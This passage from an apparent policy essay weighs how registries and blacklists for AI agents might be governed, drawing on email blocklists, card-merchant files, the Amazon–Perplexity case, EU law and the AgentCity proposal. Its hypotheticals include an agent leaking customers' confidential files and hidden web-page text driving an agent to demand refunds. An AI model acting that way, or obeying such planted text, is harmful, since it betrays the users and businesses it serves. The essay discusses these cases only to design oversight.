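The finding itself should also expire. A registry could remove a repaired fault from public view after a few months and keep a fraud finding for several years, much as the 2026 Chinese rules distinguish minor records from serious ones. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's registrations on different blockchains, is stricter. A penalty stays on the agent's main identity even after the operator unlinks the registration it came from, while a good reputation counts only as long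 as the link remains. This makes a bad record harder to shed, but a permanent penalty also gives the operator a strong reason to abandon the main identity and start again. An end date would give the operator a reason to keep that identity and wait for the penalty to expire.

### Stopping a dangerous agent first

If an agent is sending customers' confidential files to a stranger, two weeks is too long to wait, so the marketplace has to stop the agent first and hear the operator afterwards. Chinese courts also act first and hear objections later, even when there is no emergency, because a listing takes effect on the day of the decision. But a court that fears Chen will hide her money can freeze her account without publishing her name.

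Whether to suspend an agent before a hearing depends on the likely harm as well as the evidence. Suppose the complaint is true with probability *p*, a guilty agent would do *h* dollars of harm a day, and a suspension costs an innocent agent *c* dollars a day. Suspending it immediately is worthwhile if

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If a fifth of complaints are true, as in one of the earlier screening examples, and a suspended innocent agent would lose $10 a day, suspension during the review is worthwhile only if a guilty agent would do more than $40 of harm a day. A translator that takes three orders a day at $35 each and delivers nonsense does up to $105 of harm a day, so the marketplace should suspend it if customers pay in advance. If the money is held in escrow, customers mostly lose time, and the agent can probably keep working during the review. For an agent that might leak a $5,000 manual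 every day, suspension is worthwhile even if only one complaint in 500 is true.

A rival could easily exploit a threshold that low, because any accusation of leaking would stop a competitor's agent. The marketplace should therefore require evidence it can check quickly, such as a test in which the agent sends a harmless marked file to an outside address. It should also count the losses of customers who depend on the agent, which may be much larger than the agent's own loss of $10 a day.

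An emergency stop could last three days, and a named person would be responsible for ordering it. It would then end automatically unless a reviewer who had seen the operator's reply extended it and gave reasons. The marketplace could also compensate innocent agents for the days they lost. If one complaint in five is true, it would pay four innocent agents $30 each for every offender it stopped, a total of $120. That is a modest cost for stopping a serious leak, and it would discourage the marketplace from suspending agents over trivial complaints.

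## Deciding who keeps the list and under what law

Notice, appeals and compensation all require a list keeper that people can identify and hold to its rules. If the translation agent's operator thinks a listing is false, its options depend on whether the list belongs to a government office, a group of marketplaces, one marketplace or nobody.

### Four possible keepers

| Keeper | Who the operator can sue | Who could capture it | How fast it can act |
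|---|---|---|---|
| State body | The agency, under administrative law | The government of the day, or a well-connected industry | Usually weeks or months |
| Industry consortium | The consortium and perhaps its members | The largest members | Minutes for automatic entries, weeks for contested ones |
| Single platform | The platform, mostly under its own terms | Its own sales department | Seconds |
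| Open ledger | Whoever posted the entry, if anyone can identify them | Whoever controls the most wallets or the most popular website | Seconds to post, possibly never to correct |

A state body has the strongest powers. It can make companies reveal who controls them, and its lists can bind everyone in the country. But officials can use a list for their own purposes, as those in Rongcheng did against petitioners, and the right to sue offers less protection where courts won't treat a listing as a punishment, as many in China won't.

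Some possible consortium members already work on agent identity. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, names GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide numbering system for companies, and FIDO, an alliance that sets login standards. Both have experience establishing identity, which is a different task from judging whether a translation was fraudulent.

Although an open ledger such as ERC-8004 has no keeper in theory, most buyers see its records through a website whose owner decides which ratings to count. The operator of a rated agent may have a better chance of suing that owner, who can be located, than the anonymous wallet holder who posted the rating.

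### Email blocklists

Mail providers have used private exclusion lists since the 1990s. Spamhaus, a non-profit founded in London in 1998, publishes some of the most widely used. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the sender's internet address in the list and gets a coded answer almost immediately. The provider, not Spamhaus, then decides whether to reject the message, put it in a spam folder or deliver it.

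Software adds the addresses of infected computers, and these entries lapse soon after the spam stops. Investigators add entries to the main list by hand and set an expiry date based on how serious the problem is. Removal is free, but only the network responsible for an address can request its removal from the main list. A bakery that shares an address with a spammer must therefore persuade its hosting company to act, and no outside body hears appeals.

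Spamhaus has also used listings as leverage. In 2007 it listed the Austrian domain registry, nic.at, which had refused to cancel domains used for phishing, saying it had no legal basis to do so. The registry hadn't sent the phishing messages, but Spamhaus penalised it for refusing to act against those who had. Chinese agencies similarly penalise debtors on a court's behalf, but Spamhaus had no court judgment to enforce.

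Courts have rarely restrained Spamhaus. e360 Insight, an American marketing company, sued it in 2006 and won $11.7 million after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. An appeals court threw out that award. A trial judge then awarded about $27,000, which the appeals court cut to $3 in 2011 because e360 had not proved its losses. The courts did not decide whether e360 deserved to be listed.

Competition between lists is probably a stronger restraint. A provider that loses too much wanted mail can switch to another list or stop using lists altogether, and its customers will complain if it doesn't. But the bakery is not the list's customer, and it gains little from this competition if the few providers that handle most of its mail all use the same list. Another list, UCEPROTECT, sells faster removal, so it can earn money from the addresses it lists.

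### The file of terminated merchants

Mastercard's file of terminated merchants, now called MATCH, is closer to an agent blacklist because it covers businesses that take customers' money. An acquirer, the bank or processor that handles a shop's card payments, must check it before accepting a new merchant. An acquirer that closes a merchant's account for a listed reason, such as fraud, insolvency or poor data security, must add the merchant within five days. The entry also names the main owners and stays on file for five years.

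Suppose the furniture importer sells 800 chairs in a month to customers with Mastercards, and ten of those customers reverse their payments, for a total of $6,000. Reversals count as excessive when they exceed 1 per cent of a month's sales and total at least $5,000. The importer's come to 1.25 per cent, so if the acquirer closes the account over them, it has to list the importer, even if the cause was a late shipment rather than fraud.

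Mastercard treats an entry as information, so another acquirer may still accept the importer, but many won't. Merchants often learn about the entry only when someone refuses them. Mastercard does not check whether the entry is accurate. Only the acquirer that made the entry can ask for its removal. It can do so if it made a mistake or if a merchant listed for poor data security has since fixed the problem, so the importer can't get off the list by refunding everyone.

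Acquirers also have more incentive to list a merchant than to leave it off. An acquirer that fails to list a bad merchant may face a claim from the next acquirer that loses money on it, while one that lists a good merchant has already dropped that customer and loses no further business. A private file can also be harsher than a state one, since most fixed-term entries on the Chinese court list last two years. An agent registry that copied this design should at least make marketplaces pay for false entries.

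### Amazon and Meta exclude other companies' agents

In two recent disputes, platforms excluded AI agents without accusing them of cheating anyone. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose assistant can shop for users. Perplexity had chosen not to identify the assistant to websites, which made it hard for Amazon to block. In March 2026, a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon, but the order never took lasting effect, and a federal appeals court cancelled it on 4 August.

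Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, held that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or California hacking law. Both laws apply to a person who accesses a computer. The court regarded Perplexity's assistant as a tool and, on the evidence so far, the shopper as the person accessing Amazon. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the shopper's computer and sent back instructions, which did not amount to accessing Amazon's systems. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the laws could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

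Amazon's evidence of harm was thin. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. According to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce those risks, and only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, which was not Amazon's.

Smith limited the ruling on Perplexity's AI shopping agent to the meaning of "access" on the facts presented, left other claims open, and wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026) therefore goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* by concluding that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the decision in place on 10 September.

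Ten days later Amazon used those terms against Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove it from the assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the site then saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) lists Amazon's complaints, including that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon also filed a new complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, which could matter because Smith's ruling depended on how Perplexity's system worked.

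For now, an American platform can write a ban on AI agents into its contract with customers and try to enforce it with software. It has no such contract with the company behind the agent, so the shopper may be the person most at risk of a penalty.

European regulators have used competition law instead. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that general-purpose AI assistants could no longer use the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, which left Meta's own assistant as the only one on WhatsApp. Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, named ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke among those people had used on WhatsApp until January. In March Meta readmitted them for a fee.

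On 9 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's competition authority, ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) gives the provisional reasons: Meta dominates consumer messaging, and the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. The full decision also rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029.

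Even this emergency procedure took almost eight months from Meta's announcement, and a small agent company could easily have failed by then. The reasoning about fees also matters for registries, because a dominant marketplace that charges newcomers a large entry fee or deposit to discourage identity resets may have to show that the amount is no higher than necessary.

Amazon and Meta both offer their own AI agents, which makes each company a poor judge of whether a competitor's agent is dangerous, though it doesn't prove that their stated reasons were false.

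### AgentCity's separation of powers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing the list keeper's work so that no one controls all of it. Agents with different owners share a blockchain, where they vote on rules for particular tasks. Software carries out the tasks under those rules and monitors the agents. Humans decide disputes and impose penalties, which fall on the agent's owner.

Suppose the translation agent suddenly starts sending files to an unknown address. Monitoring software compares this with the agent's past behaviour and automatically freezes the agent. A panel of people then examines the record and can unfreeze the agent, keep it frozen or take some of its owner's stake. The panel needs at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. Nobody with an agent involved in the case may sit on the panel, and two-thirds of the panel can vote to take a corrupt member's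 deposit.

This arrangement combines a fast temporary stop with a slower human decision, and the people who judge the evidence don't run the system that collects it. The separation is weaker for the rules on exclusion. Agents vote on budgets and deadlines, but humans set the freeze thresholds and minimum stakes through the same branch that decides disputes. The panel can also amend the constitution, so it could change a rule and then punish someone under it.

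Ruan and Zhang's estimate of the cost of bribing the panel is also optimistic. Suppose $70,000 is at stake and seven members have each deposited $10,000. They count the cost of buying five members, which is $50,000, or 71 per cent of the total. If four votes are enough to decide a case, the cost falls to $40,000. And if each member sees only a one-in-ten chance of losing the deposit, a bribe of just over $1,000 would cover the risk, so four votes might cost about $4,000.

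The current version also depends on the honesty of its official "clerk" agents, which register owners and prepare evidence for the agents' debates. Under the default settings, the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so someone would have to raise fees or cut spending. Confiscated stakes help pay for governance rewards, which could give the recipients an interest in guilty verdicts. Ruan and Zhang plan to test the complete system with simulated human judges, which can't show how real judges would respond to a bribe.

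A registry could adopt this division of roles without the blockchain. Marketplaces and operators would jointly write the grounds for listing, a monitoring company would collect evidence for a fixed fee, and an independent panel would decide cases but could not change the grounds.

### When an agent's record is about a person

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring by AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The ban applies to companies as well as governments, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The banned practice is close to the universal score that Western reporting wrongly attributed to China. Brussee notes that China has itself pledged to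 ban AI social scoring.

The ban protects natural persons, so a translation company can't normally rely on it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines make an exception for scores that combine judgments about the people in an organisation and directly affect those people. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has a similar limit but covers any information about an identifiable person, whether or not AI produced it.

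| Record | Is it personal data? | Risk under the social-scoring ban |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests of a software version that 40 companies use | No | None |
| Complaints about a company's translation agent | Usually not, unless the entry identifies the person in control | Low |
| Complaints about a self-employed translator's agent | Yes | Low if only translation marketplaces use them |
| A trust score based on how often a shopper's agent asks for refunds | Yes | High if a landlord or insurer uses it |

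Linking agents to the people who control them makes a ban harder to evade, but it brings more of the registry under data protection law. The same wallet address can be personal data for a registry keeper who has the owner's name but not for a marketplace that has no reasonable way to learn it. The EU's top court took this approach to pseudonymous data in a 2025 case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board.

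It is less clear when an agent's conduct counts as its operator's social behaviour. If the agent is only a tool, as the American court held for hacking law, its purchases are the shopper's purchases. But if hidden text on a web page made the agent demand a hundred refunds, those demands are weak evidence of the shopper's own behaviour. A registry that scored the shopper on them would make a factual mistake, and could also break the law if the consequences were serious.

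### Rights to correction

The GDPR gives a self-employed translator many of the procedural protections that Chinese debtors often lacked. A list keeper that gets information about her from someone else must normally tell her within a month. She can demand that it correct errors, and while it checks a disputed entry, she can require it to stop most uses of the data. It may keep using the data where necessary to protect other people's rights, so a fraudster can't necessarily lift a ban by objecting. If it corrects the entry, it must tell everyone it sent the entry to, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

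EU law restricts decisions about people that are made by software alone. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's top court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A registry whose score leads most marketplaces to refuse someone could face the same restrictions, which generally include a right to human review.

Accusations of crime face further limits. In the Netherlands, an organisation generally needs a permit from the data-protection authority to share a blacklist that includes suspected offences. A public ledger has a more basic problem, because nobody can erase an old entry. In 2025, European data-protection authorities advised against putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so would conflict with people's rights, and said that technical impossibility was no excuse for failing to comply.

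US credit-reporting law is a useful model because it puts duties on everyone who handles a record. A credit bureau must investigate a dispute for free, usually within 30 days, and delete anything it can't verify. The lender that supplied the information must investigate too. Most negative information must be removed after seven years. A business that refuses someone because of a report must say so and name the bureau. Under a similar rule, an AI agent's operator would know where a false entry came from, whereas listed merchants and Chinese debtors have often had to find out for themselves.

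These duties don't guarantee accuracy. A 2013 Federal Trade Commission study found that one in five consumers disputed an error on at least one credit report and had a bureau correct it. About 5 per cent had errors that could make loans or insurance more expensive. The law also protects only individuals, so most companies that run agents would need a contract or a new law to get the same rights.

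Companies already have some protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, larger online marketplaces must give reasons when they suspend a trader's account and offer a complaints process that isn't fully automated. A company can also sue for defamation. In 1976 the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that a Vermont builder was bankrupt, because a teenage employee at the agency had confused the builder with one of the builder's former workers, who had filed for bankruptcy. The agency sent a correction but wouldn't tell the builder who had received the report. In 1985 the US Supreme Court upheld a $350,000 award to the builder.

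### Agreements to refuse

A list that competitors share can also break competition law. In 1914 the US Supreme Court ruled against lumber retailers who had circulated a list of wholesalers that sold directly to the public. The retailers remained free to buy from anyone on it, but the court inferred from the list's purpose that they had agreed to a boycott. In 1925 it allowed cement manufacturers to protect themselves against fraud by exchanging information about contractors who were using their contracts to obtain more cement than they were entitled to.

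By the same logic, marketplaces could probably tell each other that an operator took thirty payments and delivered nothing. They would risk legal trouble if they listed an operator for undercutting their fees, or agreed that every member must refuse any operator that one of them listed.

In 1985 the US Supreme Court considered whether a buying cooperative had broken competition law by expelling an office-supplies retailer without notice or a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. A small consortium therefore has much more freedom to exclude than one whose list decides who can trade at all.

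Similarly, the EU's top court held in 2006 that a shared register of borrowers did not in principle restrict competition, provided that the market wasn't highly concentrated, the register didn't reveal which lender had supplied the information, and all lenders could use it on equal terms. An agent registry can't easily keep its sources anonymous, because an operator needs to know which marketplace accused it. The registry could identify the marketplace to the operator but not to other marketplaces until there is a dispute.

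American companies have legal immunity when they filter objectionable material, and makers of spam filters have relied on it. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that this immunity does not cover a security company that blocks a rival's software to harm competition. A marketplace that sells its own translation agent should therefore leave decisions about competing translation agents to someone else.

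### A public keeper or several private lists

The best argument for a public keeper is that exclusion from a whole market is too serious a penalty for competitors to impose. A public body can compel a bank to say who owns a wallet, give the operator a hearing before someone who doesn't compete with it, and make corrections that bind everyone who uses the list. Acquirers and mail providers have no comparable duty to the importer or the bakery. If the list covers only operators that have defied a court or arbitration decision, the public body also has better evidence than any marketplace could gather from customer complaints.

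Several private lists would be faster, and their mistakes would do less damage. If ten marketplaces keep separate lists, a translator wrongly listed by one can still work on the other nine. No government can exclude an operator everywhere because it dislikes what the operator's agents publish. Marketplaces can also abandon a bad list. Private lists work across borders, whereas a Polish authority can do little about an operator in a country that won't cooperate.

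That argument depends on the lists staying separate. If every payment company consults the same file, as card acquirers do, the operator faces a single private list keeper that has fewer duties than a court. A legislature could therefore leave small lists under ordinary contract and data-protection law, and impose credit-bureau duties once a list affects access to, say, a fifth of a market. Those duties would protect operators that are companies as well as individuals, and an independent tribunal would hear appeals. Market-wide exclusion would remain up to a public body, which would act only on a decision that the operator had a real chance to contest.
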